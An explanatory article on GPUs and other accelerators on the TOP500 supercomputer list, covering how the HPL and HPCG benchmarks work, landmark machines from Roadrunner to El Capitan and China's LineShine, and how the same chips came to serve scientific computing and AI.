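# GPUs and other accelerators on the TOP500, and the shared hardware of scientific computing and AI

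## What does the TOP500 measure, and why do accelerators score well on it?

The TOP500, published every June and November since 1993, ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers known to its compilers. It uses a single test, which measures how fast a machine solves a very large system of linear equations. Most machines on the list now do most of that work on accelerators, processors that work alongside a general-purpose CPU (central processing unit) and carry out many arithmetic operations at once. Most accelerators are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first made for drawing images and now also train and run AI models. In June 2026, 276 of the 500 systems used accelerators, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

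Entry is voluntary. Someone connected with the machine runs the benchmark and submits the result, with a description of the site, the processors and the memory. Under its guidelines, TOP500 checks a random sample of entries by asking suppliers for direct contact with the site, and it excludes machines assembled only to run the benchmark. It cannot rank a machine that nobody submits. In November 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China had several exascale-class machines (capable of about 10^18 operations a second) but no longer took part. Seven months later, TOP500 (2026) announced a new number one, a Chinese system called LineShine that had not appeared on any earlier list.

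### How the benchmark works

The test is High Performance Linpack, or HPL. It grew out of a table at the back of the 1979 user manual for the Linpack software library. The table listed how long 23 computers took to solve a 100-by-100 problem. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". HPL has no fixed problem size. The computer solves the equation Ax = b for the unknowns x, where A is an n-by-n matrix of random numbers. The matrix is dense, meaning that almost none of its entries are zero.

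Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* describes the procedure. The program rewrites A as the product of two triangular matrices, L and U, because a computer can solve triangular equations one unknown at a time. It cuts A into square blocks and distributes them so that every processor has work until near the end. It then factorises the leftmost columns, a strip one block wide called a panel, swapping rows so that it always divides by the largest available entry, which keeps rounding errors small. Next it sends the finished panel to the other processors, which use it to update the rest of the matrix, mostly by multiplying blocks together and subtracting the products. The program repeats these steps on the smaller matrix that remains. After the last panel, it works back through U to find x, regenerates the original A and b, and checks that the error in the solution is acceptably small.

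The score is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the time. Eliminating the k-th unknown changes about (n − k)² entries, each by one multiplication and one subtraction. Summing 2(n − k)² over all n unknowns gives about (2/3)n³ operations. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, used an n of 24,768,000 (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), which means about 10^22 operations and a matrix that fills 4.9 petabytes of memory. At its measured speed, the run lasted about 93 minutes. Entrants choose n, and usually pick the largest that fits in memory, because the arithmetic grows with the cube of n and the data only with its square.

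TOP500 entrants may rewrite the solver for their own hardware, but the arithmetic must be FP64, meaning that each number occupies 64 bits. The rules forbid three shortcuts: Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer operations; solving at lower precision and then correcting the answer; and emulating floating-point arithmetic in software with integers. A chip's speed on shorter numbers, which matters a great deal for AI, therefore does not raise a system's TOP500 score.

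Each entry lists two speeds in floating-point operations per second (flop/s). Rmax, the speed measured on HPL, determines the rank. Rpeak is the calculated speed at which the hardware would perform FP64 additions and multiplications if every arithmetic unit were busy on every clock cycle. A petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s and an exaflop/s is 10^18.

### Why this suits an accelerator

Nearly all of HPL's arithmetic is in the update step. Factorising the panels accounts for roughly 3b/4n of the arithmetic, which is less than one part in 100,000 for El Capitan's matrix with blocks 256 wide. HPL therefore runs at very nearly the speed of block multiplication, provided that the rest of the program does not delay it.

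Multiplying two b-by-b blocks takes 2b³ operations, because each of the b² results needs b multiplications and b additions. The two blocks and the result contain only about 3b² numbers. That is about 2b/3 operations per number, so a bigger block means more work for every number the chip fetches from memory. Bigger blocks help because fetching is slow compared with arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, the GPU in Microsoft's Eagle system, can perform about 67 trillion FP64 operations a second on matrix multiplication, while its memory supplies roughly 420 billion FP64 numbers a second. To stay busy, it has to do about 160 operations on each number. This requires blocks about 240 wide, and HPL can easily use blocks that large.

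A CPU can reuse data in the same way, but it has fewer arithmetic units. Its designers devote much of the chip's area to control circuits, which predict the outcome of branches and reorder instructions, and to cache, the small fast memory that holds recently used data. This suits an operating system or a database, where the next step often depends on the last. GPU designers give far more of the area to arithmetic. Large groups of units carry out the same instruction on different numbers, and when one group has to wait for data, the chip switches to another. Block multiplication is close to ideal for such a chip because the work is uniform and all of it is known in advance.

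Accelerators also make machines more energy-efficient. El Capitan and Fugaku, a CPU-only Japanese machine installed four years earlier, both draw a little under 30 megawatts during the test, but El Capitan is four times as fast. Some of that gap is due to Fugaku's age. LineShine, a new CPU-only machine, achieves 52 gigaflop/s per watt compared with El Capitan's 61, so a CPU with hundreds of slow cores can come fairly close. Still, the ten most efficient machines in June 2026 all used accelerators, achieving 66 to 73 gigaflop/s per watt.

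An accelerator usually cannot run a machine by itself. The CPU, or host, runs the operating system and the main program. It copies data into the accelerator's memory, starts a routine there and collects the result. The host can do other work while the routine runs. In many versions of HPL, it factorises the next panel while the accelerators finish the current update. Netlib calls the general technique look-ahead.

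The connection between the CPU and the GPU is the weak point. A standard link of the H100's generation carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, roughly a fiftieth of the bandwidth of the GPU's own memory. If every number had to cross that link, the GPU would need to perform more than 8,000 operations on each one to stay busy, which would require matrix blocks about 12,500 numbers wide. HPL can avoid this by keeping the matrix in the accelerators' memory and sending only panels back and forth. A program that alternates between small amounts of arithmetic on the GPU and the CPU may spend most of its time copying data, and can end up slower than it was on the CPU alone.

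### El Capitan and Fugaku on two tests

Many scientific programs do very different calculations from HPL. When a simulation divides the air or a steel beam into small cells, each cell interacts only with its neighbours, so the resulting matrix is sparse, meaning that almost all its entries are zero. A second benchmark, High Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG), solves equations of this kind. Its central operation multiplies a sparse matrix by a list of numbers, using each stored entry for one multiplication and one addition per pass. At two operations per number, the H100's memory could supply data fast enough for only a little over 1 percent of the arithmetic the chip can do. HPCG's *FAQ* says that the speed of the memory system is expected to dominate the unoptimised version of the test. It also says that HPCG is offered as an alternative ranking, with no plan to abolish HPL.

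The June 2026 results, in petaflop/s, come out as follows.

| System | Processors | Rpeak | HPL (Rmax) | Share of peak | HPCG | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | CPU and GPU | 2,821 | 1,809 | 64% | 17.41 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | CPU only | 537 | 442 | 82% | 16.00 | 3.0% |
| LineShine | CPU only | 2,736 | 2,198 | 80% | 22.00 | 0.8% |

El Capitan is 4.1 times as fast as Fugaku on HPL but only 9 percent faster on HPCG. This suggests that a research group whose code behaves like HPCG would gain very little by moving from Fugaku, ninth on the list, to El Capitan, which is second.

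Accelerated machines score well on HPL because their peak is very high and they reach more than half of it. They do not necessarily get closer to their peak than other machines do, and El Capitan falls well short of Fugaku by that measure. Accelerators speed up the block multiplication but not the network, so processors spend a larger share of the run waiting for panels. The shortfall is not inevitable, since JUPITER Booster, a German machine with NVIDIA GPUs, matches Fugaku's 82 percent. These percentages are inexact. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) cautions that Rpeak is based on the CPU's advertised clock rate, which a chip may exceed in practice.

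A machine's share of peak on HPCG depends more on the ratio of its memory speed to its arithmetic speed than on whether it uses GPUs. LineShine has no GPUs, yet its share is much nearer to El Capitan's than to Fugaku's. Fugaku's share is higher because each of its processors can fetch about 0.3 bytes for every operation it could perform at peak, compared with less than 0.1 for El Capitan's chips. The HPCG table in TOP500 (2026) also lists Japan's Earth Simulator, whose NEC vector processors work through long rows of numbers and have fast memory to supply them. It scores 0.75 petaflop/s on HPCG and 10 on HPL. Miyabi-G, a newer Japanese machine with NVIDIA chips, is almost five times as fast on HPL but slightly slower on HPCG.

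Arithmetic speed may also be growing faster than memory bandwidth. In an older HPCG ranking, Summit, an American machine from the late 2010s with NVIDIA GPUs, reached 1.5 percent of its peak, more than twice El Capitan's share. Two machines with chips from different makers are weak evidence for a trend, but the difference is what we would expect if designers found arithmetic units cheaper to add than memory bandwidth.

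The list's compilers acknowledge on TOP500's *About* page that no other realistic application gets a higher share of peak than Linpack, and they complain of politicians who treat the rank as valid for every application. They defend the benchmark because it runs on almost any machine, has stayed comparable over decades, and gives a new system a first test of reliability. An HPL score is probably best read as an upper limit on the performance of real applications. Codes built on large dense matrices, such as some in quantum chemistry, may come reasonably near it, while a weather model will usually fall far below. HPCG is towards the low end of the range and is no better as a general measure of scientific usefulness. Neither score shows whether anyone has rewritten the code a scientist needs so that it runs on GPUs.

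### What the list counts as accelerated

On the TOP500, an accelerated system is one whose entry names an accelerator or co-processor. *TOP500 Nov2015*, a copy of the list's data from November 2015, has one column for the accelerator's name and another for the number of cores it contributes. The first row is China's Tianhe-2, which has 2,736,000 of its 3,120,000 cores on Intel Xeon Phi cards.

Whether a chip is classed as an accelerator depends more on its role in the machine than on its design. Tianhe-2's Xeon Phi, a 57-core chip related to ordinary Intel CPUs, counted as an accelerator because it sat on a card beside a host processor. LineShine's 304-core LX2 and Fugaku's 48-core chip do not count because they are themselves the host processors.

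Some newer chips make the distinction between CPUs and accelerators less clear by combining a CPU and a GPU. AMD's MI300A, in El Capitan, puts CPU cores and a GPU in one package with shared memory, so data doesn't have to be copied between host and accelerator. NVIDIA's GH200, in JUPITER Booster, connects a CPU and a GPU by a link several times faster than the standard one. Both chips count as accelerators, so 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, describes LineShine as the only one of the five exascale systems without accelerators.

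The accelerated share of the list can be measured by count or by performance. The share by count is the fraction of the 500 systems that have accelerators, which was 55 percent in June 2026. The share by performance is the fraction of the list's total flop/s that those systems supply. It depends heavily on a few very large machines, because the top ten hold more than half of the total Rmax. LineShine, which uses only CPUs, accounts for 12 percent of the total, so its arrival changed the share by performance substantially even though it added only one system to the count.

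The accelerated share of performance also depends on whether one adds up Rmax or Rpeak. In June 2026, eight of the top ten systems (80 percent) were accelerated. They supplied 73 percent of the ten systems' combined Rmax and 77 percent of their combined Rpeak. The Rpeak share is higher because LineShine and Fugaku turn more of their peak into measured speed than most of the accelerated systems do. Without LineShine, accelerated systems would supply 94 percent of the remaining nine systems' Rmax.

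## How did accelerators come to supply most of the list's performance?

In June 2008 only two systems on the TOP500 used accelerators. By November 2025 more than half did, and those systems supplied 86 percent of the list's combined peak performance. Nine machines mark the main steps in this growth.

| System | First listed | Accelerators | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Accelerators' part of Rpeak | Power (MW) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
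|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 12,240 IBM PowerXCell 8i | 1.026 | 97% | 2.35 | 0.44 |
| Tianhe-1A | Nov 2010 | 7,168 NVIDIA M2050 | 2.566 | 79% | 4.04 | 0.64 |
| Titan | Nov 2012 | 18,688 NVIDIA K20X | 17.59 | 90% | 8.21 | 2.14 |
| Summit | June 2018 | 26,136 NVIDIA V100 | 122.3 | 97% | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Sierra | June 2018 | 17,280 NVIDIA V100 | 71.6 | 96% | – | – |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 38,416 AMD MI250X | 1,353 | 99% | 24.6 | 55.0 |
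| Aurora | Nov 2023 | 63,744 Intel GPU Max | 1,012 | 96% | 38.7 | 26.2 |
| El Capitan | Nov 2024 | 45,000 AMD MI300A | 1,809 | 99% | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| JUPITER Booster | June 2025 | 23,536 NVIDIA GH200 | 1,000 | 93% | 15.8 | 63.3 |

The first five rows show each machine's debut score, and the last four show scores from June 2026. Except for Roadrunner, the accelerators' share of peak performance is an estimate based on the processors' core counts and clock rates.

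### Roadrunner

IBM built Roadrunner for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which needed it mainly to simulate nuclear weapons. Each node, a small computer within the larger one, combined two dual-core AMD Opteron CPUs with four PowerXCell 8i chips, a variant of the Cell processor in Sony's PlayStation 3. The laboratory's *First to Break the petaFLOPS Barrier* (2008) gives a peak of 1.33 petaflop/s for the Cells and 0.044 for the Opterons. The 17 units that ran the benchmark had 180 nodes each, for a total of 12,240 Cells. Some accounts give 12,960, which is the number 18 units would contain.

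The main argument for this design was that it used less electricity. HPCwire (2008) estimated that a petaflop machine made only of x86 chips, the ordinary CPUs from Intel and AMD, would need at least 5 megawatts before cooling, about twice what Roadrunner drew. That estimate may be slightly high. In the same month, TOP500 reported up to 265 megaflop/s per watt for Intel's newest x86 blades. At that efficiency, matching Roadrunner's score would take 3.9 megawatts, although large machines tend to be less efficient than small ones. IBM's Blue Gene/P, which had many slow CPU cores and no accelerators, reached 371 megaflop/s per watt, or about 2.8 megawatts for the same score. Accelerators therefore saved a lot of power compared with commodity CPUs, but much less compared with a CPU designed for supercomputers.

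Roadrunner was difficult to program. A Cell chip has one conventional core and eight small arithmetic cores, and each small core can work only on data in its own 256-kilobyte memory. The small cores have no cache to fetch data automatically, so the programmer had to write instructions to bring in each piece of data, preferably while the core was still working on the previous piece, and to send the results back. A Roadrunner program had three parts, one each for the Opterons, the Cell's conventional core and its small cores. The Opterons and the Cells also stored the bytes of a number in opposite orders, so programs had to reverse them when moving data between the two.

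HPL ran well despite this. Three blocks of 64 by 64 numbers take up 96 kilobytes, which fits easily in a small core's 256 kilobytes of memory. Multiplying blocks of that size takes about 43 operations per number, and about 32 were enough to keep the Cell's arithmetic units busy. Roadrunner reached 74.5 percent of its peak on HPL. A code with irregular data would have been much harder to fit into the same memory.

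Los Alamos knew this was a risk. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier* (2008), two outside reviews examined whether programs could be adapted before the laboratory committed to the final phase of the roughly $120 million project. The laboratory had already received an Opteron-only cluster, so its weapons scientists could work while others converted selected parts of the physics codes. Within a week of the record run, three scientific programs were running on the full machine. Two of them, a plasma simulation and a molecular dynamics code, became finalists for the 2008 Gordon Bell Prizes in high-performance computing.

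Roadrunner stayed at number one for three lists. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2008 to June 2009* records that a small upgrade brought it to 1.105 petaflop/s in November 2008, just enough to stay ahead of Jaguar, a CPU-only machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Jaguar overtook it a year later. Around the same time, IBM dropped its plans for a larger Cell chip. Los Alamos switched Roadrunner off in March 2013, by which time newer machines could match its speed on half the power or less.

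The effort of programming the Cell probably contributed to the end of the product line, as did the small market for its supercomputer version, which was a separate product because games consoles had no use for fast FP64 arithmetic. By 2010 a single NVIDIA GPU had about five times that version's FP64 peak. TSUBAME in Tokyo, the other hybrid machine on the June 2008 list, used accelerator boards from a small company, ClearSpeed, but TSUBAME's technical lead told HPCwire that his team was already looking at NVIDIA gaming cards.

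### Tianhe-1A, Titan and Summit

Tianhe-1A, at the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin, became the first machine with GPUs to top the list in November 2010. It had two Intel CPUs for every GPU, and the CPUs supplied about a fifth of its peak performance, too much to leave idle. Its version of HPL therefore had to divide the block multiplications between the two kinds of chip so that neither waited long for the other. The GPUs had only 3 gigabytes of memory each, about 21 of the machine's 262 terabytes, so a matrix large enough for a good score had to stay in the CPUs' memory, with blocks crossing the slow link to the GPUs and back. Tianhe-1A reached only 55 percent of its peak, a much lower share than Roadrunner.

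Titan took first place two years later. Oak Ridge built it inside Jaguar's old cabinets, with one 16-core Opteron and one NVIDIA K20X in every node. Its peak performance was more than ten times Jaguar's, but it used only slightly more electricity. The GPUs supplied 90 percent of that peak, so a program that ran only on the CPUs could use at most a tenth of it. Such a program would have gained little from the upgrade, so Oak Ridge had set up a team to rework six important codes before the GPUs arrived.

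China's Tianhe-2, with 48,000 of Intel's Xeon Phi cards, then led the list from June 2013 to November 2015. According to TOP500 (2018), its operators later replaced the cards with Chinese Matrix-2000 coprocessors, which raised its score from 33.9 to 61.4 petaflop/s for less than 4 percent more power.

Summit, at Oak Ridge, and Sierra, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, entered the list in June 2018 in first and third place. Each node had two IBM Power9 CPUs, with six V100 GPUs on Summit and four on Sierra. NVIDIA's NVLink connected the CPUs and GPUs. On Summit it carried about 50 gigabytes a second in each direction for every GPU, roughly three times as much as a standard link of the time, which eased the bottleneck that had held back Tianhe-1A. Six months later, improved scores of 143.5 petaflop/s for Summit and 94.6 for Sierra put them first and second (Feldman, 2018,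 *China Extends Supercomputer Share on TOP500 List, US Dominates in Total Performance*). Summit's GPUs could also do very fast low-precision arithmetic for AI.

Summit was seven times as fast as Titan, which was six years older, but used only 7 percent more power. *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (Strohmaier, 2018) lists Titan at 8.21 megawatts and Summit at 8.8. A laboratory that had to build a new electricity supply for every machine could not have upgraded on that scale.

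### The exascale machines

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was the first system on the TOP500 to pass an exaflop/s, in June 2022. AMD, which made its chips, calls it the world's first exascale system, which is doubtful if unsubmitted machines count. Morgan (2026), in *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, argues that China was ahead and describes two machines that never entered the ranking: OceanLight, which uses only CPUs and has a peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3A, which has a peak of 2.05 exaflop/s.

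Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and El Capitan, at Livermore, followed. Aurora uses Intel GPUs, and El Capitan uses AMD chips that combine a CPU and a GPU. JUPITER Booster reached 1.000 exaflop/s in November 2025 and, according to TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), was the first exascale system on the list outside the United States.

These machines depend on large gains in energy efficiency since Roadrunner. El Capitan is about 1,760 times as fast as Roadrunner on HPL but draws 13 times the power. At Roadrunner's 437 megaflop/s per watt, it would need 4.1 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. But most of the improvement came from better chip manufacturing, which also helps CPUs. Accelerators don't guarantee efficiency either, since Aurora has them and uses more than twice as much energy per operation as El Capitan.

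### Leaders without accelerators

Accelerated machines led 23 of the 38 editions of the TOP500 from June 2008 to November 2026. Six machines that used only CPUs led the other 15: Jaguar, Japan's K computer, the American Sequoia, China's Sunway TaihuLight, Fugaku and LineShine. A machine can therefore be the fastest on this test without accelerators, though it is harder to say whether it can be affordable without them.

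TaihuLight led the list from June 2016 to November 2017 with 93 petaflop/s from 260-core Chinese processors. In June 2018 it was the most efficient system without accelerators, at 6.05 gigaflop/s per watt, according to TOP500. That was nearly three times Titan's figure but less than half of Summit's. Its design also handled sparse-matrix work poorly, which HPL does not measure. On HPCG, the benchmark for such work, it achieved 0.4 percent of its peak, compared with 1.6 percent for Summit and 5.3 percent for the older K computer.

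Fugaku did better, at 14.8 gigaflop/s per watt. That is about the same as Summit's 14.7 in November 2018, although Fugaku is two years newer. Accelerated machines have since become far more efficient than both.

LineShine, number one since June 2026, is the most serious test of whether accelerators are necessary. Its core count implies that 45,360 LX2 processors ran the HPL benchmark, almost the same as El Capitan's 45,000 accelerators. Each LX2 has a peak of about 60 teraflop/s (trillion operations a second) in FP64, and each of El Capitan's chips has about 63. The two machines therefore have similar theoretical peaks, and LineShine is faster because it reaches a larger share of its peak on HPL.

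The LX2 reaches this speed in much the same way as an accelerator. Each of its cores can do 128 FP64 operations per clock cycle, compared with 32 for a Fugaku core and 16 for a core in Frontier's AMD CPUs. It also runs at a low clock rate of 1.55 gigahertz, which saves power. Unlike an accelerator, it has no separate host processor, and Morgan suggests that this simplicity was the attraction. Programmers spread the work across processors with ordinary message passing and don't have to move parts of it onto another chip. The practical limits are then floor space and electricity, and Morgan thinks China had enough money and power to accept a bigger machine.

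LineShine's CPU-only design does use more electricity. The machine draws 42.2 megawatts, and Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* notes that this is about 42 percent more than El Capitan, for 21.5 percent more speed. At El Capitan's 61 gigaflop/s per watt instead of its own 52, LineShine would need 36 megawatts. The difference of about 6 megawatts adds up to some 54 gigawatt-hours over a year at full load, which is expensive but not prohibitive for a national laboratory. Some of the efficiency gap may also come from manufacturing, since export controls limit Chinese access to the most advanced chipmaking processes.

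LineShine leads on HPCG as well as Linpack, so Tom's Hardware seems to go too far in arguing that FP64 Linpack is the only kind of work where such a CPU can still compete with accelerators. But LineShine falls behind when a program can use shorter numbers. On HPL-MxP, a benchmark that does most of its arithmetic at lower precision and then corrects the answer, TOP500 lists 7.9 exaflop/s for LineShine and 16.7 for El Capitan.

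The CPU-only leaders since Jaguar also all used processors designed largely for supercomputing, usually with government money. Most centres can't commission a chip and have to choose from what is on sale, so their alternative to a GPU is a general-purpose server CPU, a much weaker competitor than the LX2. The lack of a stronger CPU on the market probably explains more of the spread of accelerators down the list than the record of the number-one systems does.

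### Share by count and by performance

The growth in the number of accelerated systems has been steady since 2017, and the performance share is harder to reconstruct.

| List | Accelerated systems | Share by count | Share by performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 2 | 0.4% | about 9% of Rmax |
| November 2017 | 101 | 20.2% | – |
| June 2018 | 110 | 22.0% | at least 32% of Rmax |
| November 2018 | 137 | 27.4% | at least 33% of Rmax |
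| November 2024 | 210 | 42.0% | – |
| June 2025 | 234 | 46.8% | – |
| November 2025 | 255 | 51.0% | 86.2% of Rpeak |
| June 2026 | 276 | 55.2% | roughly 77–79% of Rpeak (estimate) |
| November 2026 | 291 | 58.2% | – |

Most of the counts come from TOP500. The 2008 figure is from HPCwire, and those for November 2024 and June 2025 are from GuruFocus' *Nvidia Powers Half of Top Supercomputers; AMD Leads in CPU Cores* (2025). *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю* (Karasev, 2026) gives 291 systems for November 2026 and 275 for June, one fewer than TOP500 reported at the time.

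The number of accelerated systems at the starting point depends on the definition. TOP500 counted three systems with Cell processors in June 2008, while HPCwire counted only two hybrids, Roadrunner and TSUBAME. The two Cell systems other than Roadrunner were probably clusters that used the Cell as their main processor. Roadrunner and TSUBAME together supplied 1.09 of the list's 11.7 petaflop/s, nearly all of it from Roadrunner.

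Accelerated systems supplied at least 32 percent of the list's performance in June 2018. Six of them were in the top ten, and their scores in TOP500's highlights add up to 312 petaflop/s. The other 104 must each have scored at least 0.716 petaflop/s, the entry level for the list. That makes a minimum of 387 out of 1,220 petaflop/s. The true share was higher, but below 60 percent, where the scale on Strohmaier's chart of the share ends. The same method gives the minimum for November 2018.

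*Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (The Next Platform, 2025) attributes 19.11 of the 22.16 exaflop/s of peak performance on the November 2025 list, or 86 percent, to accelerated systems. This is a share of Rpeak, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier figures, but the increase would be large even if the 2018 share were 60 percent. Much of the increase came from the exascale machines Frontier, Aurora, El Capitan and JUPITER, which together had a peak of about 8 exaflop/s. The average accelerated system had a peak of 75 petaflop/s, six times that of the average CPU-only system.

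The rest of the increase came from ordinary replacement. New machines push the slowest ones off the list every six months, and most new machines now have accelerators. In 2018 Strohmaier noted that industrial users were finally adopting accelerators, and that accelerated machines made up about a quarter of new systems over the two latest lists. Of the 45 systems that joined in November 2025, 34 had accelerators, and the 11 without them supplied 9.4 percent of the new peak performance.

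LineShine, a CPU-only system, then reversed part of the trend on its own. Adding its 2.74 exaflop/s of peak performance to the November 2025 total, and changing nothing else, cuts the accelerated share from 86 to 77 percent. Removing El Capitan, which has a slightly higher peak, would have cut the share by only two points. LineShine has a larger effect because all the CPU-only systems together had just 3.05 exaflop/s before it arrived, so it nearly doubled their total.

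The actual share in June 2026 was probably a little above 77 percent, because other accelerated machines joined the list at the same time. The largest of these, HPC7, belongs to the Italian energy company Eni and has a peak of 0.86 exaflop/s. If all the remaining growth also came from accelerated systems, the share would be about 79 percent. Over those six months, accelerated systems' share of the machines on the list rose by four points, while their share of its performance fell by at least seven.

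## How did the same chips come to serve science and AI, and what was NVIDIA's part?

Neural networks and HPL both spend most of their time multiplying matrices. A layer of a neural network takes a list of m numbers and produces k new ones, each a weighted sum of the inputs passed through a simple function. The weights form an m-by-k matrix. If the network processes a batch of B examples together, their inputs form a B-by-m matrix, and the layer multiplies the two. Training takes three multiplications of this size per layer. The first computes the outputs, and the other two compute how the error depends on the layer's inputs and on its weights.

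If B, m and k are all 4,096, each multiplication performs about 2,700 operations for every number it reads or writes, more than enough to keep a GPU busy. With a single example instead of a batch, the layer multiplies a matrix by a list and performs only two operations per weight, so memory speed limits how fast it runs. Training a large network therefore resembles HPL, while generating one reply for one user is closer to HPCG.

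The main difference is accuracy. HPL requires FP64, but a neural network learns from noisy estimates based on small samples of its data, so a little rounding error rarely matters.

### From graphics to CUDA

Graphics chips were fast at arithmetic for years before scientists could use them conveniently. In the early 2000s a programmer had to express a calculation as a drawing. The program stored its numbers as the colours of an image, drew a rectangle so that the chip ran a short routine for every pixel, and read the answer from the resulting picture. *Brook for GPUs* (Buck et al., 2004) presented a language from Stanford that hid most of these steps. Ian Buck then joined NVIDIA and worked on CUDA, which the company announced in November 2006 and released in full the next year.

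CUDA let programmers write GPU code in a version of C. The programmer writes one routine, and the chip runs it in thousands of threads, each on different data. Threads in the same group share a small, fast memory on the chip, where they can keep blocks of the matrices they are multiplying. Most users never had to write that code, because NVIDIA supplied a library of standard linear algebra routines that let a program multiply two matrices with a single call.

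NVIDIA's first GPUs for computing had no FP64 arithmetic. The Tesla C1060 of 2008 added it, but at 78 gigaflop/s, about a twelfth of the chip's single-precision (32-bit, or FP32) peak. The next design, described in NVIDIA's white paper *Fermi* (2009), raised FP64 to half the FP32 rate, or 515 gigaflop/s on the first data-centre cards. It also added error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair a flipped bit. Such an error might spoil one pixel for one frame in a game, but it can ruin the result of a simulation that runs for days on thousands of GPUs without anyone noticing. Tianhe-1A used chips of this generation.

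Deep learning researchers began using GPUs with the cheaper cards in the same product line. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported training networks up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core CPU. One network with 100 million adjustable parameters took about a day to train instead of several weeks. A year later, Cireşan and colleagues used a gaming card to train a large, simple network that misread 0.35 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits.

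The result that persuaded most of the field came in 2012. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network of 60 million weights on 1.2 million photographs. Training took five to six days on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. In that year's ImageNet contest, their system's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

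These projects needed CUDA and fast matrix multiplication on a card that a student could afford. They did not need the fast FP64 or error-correcting memory that NVIDIA had added for scientists. NVIDIA's most important contribution to AI at this stage was probably supporting CUDA on its gaming cards as well as its supercomputer products.

AI researchers soon adopted methods from supercomputing. In *Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems*, Coates and colleagues (2013) linked GPU servers using InfiniBand, a fast network common in supercomputers, and the message-passing software that simulations use. They trained a network with a billion weights on three machines in a couple of days, and one with 11 billion weights on sixteen machines.

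### Tensor cores and Summit

In 2017 NVIDIA put tensor cores, which were designed for neural networks, into the V100, its main chip for scientific computing. In one clock cycle, each of the chip's 640 tensor cores multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of 16-bit numbers (FP16) and adds the result to a third matrix, which can hold 32-bit numbers (FP32). This takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. At 1.53 gigahertz, the chip reaches 125 teraflop/s, 16 times its peak of 7.8 teraflop/s for 64-bit numbers (FP64).

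Multiplying shorter numbers takes much less circuitry. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits, which is 11 for FP16 and 53 for FP64, so an FP64 multiplier takes about 23 times as much space as an FP16 one. A tensor core also carries out many operations per instruction, which reduces the control circuitry needed.

FP16 alone isn't quite enough for training. Each step changes a weight by a tiny amount, and rounding can erase a change smaller than about a two-thousandth of the weight. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Micikevicius and colleagues (2017) therefore did the large multiplications in FP16 but kept an FP32 copy of every weight to collect the small changes.

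Scientific computing and AI visibly met on the June 2018 list. Feldman (2018) reported NVIDIA's calculation that its GPUs in new machines supplied 56 percent of the flop/s added to the list, mostly through Summit, Sierra and Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI). Those three machines together scored 214 petaflop/s, and the list's total had grown by about 375 petaflop/s, so the figure is plausible as a share of net growth. It would be lower as a share of the new machines' total performance, because part of that performance only replaced systems that had dropped off the list.

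Summit's tensor cores had a combined peak of more than 3 exaflop/s, more than 25 times its HPL score of 122.3 petaflop/s. That ratio overstates the hardware's advantage at low precision because it compares a theoretical maximum with a measurement. According to Feldman, Summit's planners did not originally conceive it as an AI machine, while ABCI's planners intended theirs for both science and AI from the start.

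Kurth and colleagues (2018) used 27,360 of Summit's GPUs to train a network to mark tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) pixel by pixel in the output of a climate model. *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, which describes the work, shared the 2018 Gordon Bell Prize. Training sustained 326 petaflop/s in FP32. With FP16 on the tensor cores, it sustained 999 petaflop/s and peaked at 1.13 exaflop/s. FP16 made training three times as fast, although the V100's peak rate is eight times as high in FP16 as in FP32. The tensor cores ran at about 29 percent of their peak, probably because much of the time went on moving data and on steps other than large matrix multiplications.

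The other winning project used tensor cores for science without a neural network. Joubert and colleagues compared human genomes to look for combinations of genes linked to chronic pain and opioid addiction. They rewrote the comparisons as matrix multiplications and reached more than 2.3 × 10^18 operations a second on Summit. The counting lost no accuracy in FP16, which represents small whole numbers exactly.

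NVIDIA designed one chip for both AI and simulation, while Google and several start-ups were making chips for AI alone. Buck, by then an NVIDIA vice president, argued that supporting 64-bit work, machine learning and visualisation on one chip was worth more than any gain from specialising, even though some customers would use only part of it. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in that view, but there was also a practical case for it. The V100 could deliver about 7 teraflop/s in FP64, which made it a good chip for simulation even with its tensor cores idle, and by NVIDIA's count 554 scientific and technical codes already ran on its GPUs. A laboratory could therefore buy Summit for its existing programs and also use it for AI.

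### Getting FP64 answers from low-precision units

Most simulations can't simply switch to FP16, but some can do the bulk of their arithmetic in it and then correct the result. This method, called iterative refinement, dates from the 1940s. Langou and colleagues revived it in 2006 for processors that were much faster in FP32 than in FP64, including the Cell. To solve Ax = b, the program factorises A in low precision and uses the factors to get an approximate x. In FP64, it then computes the residual, b − Ax, which measures how far x is from satisfying the equations. It uses the same factors to solve for a correction, with the residual in place of b, then adds the correction to x and repeats.

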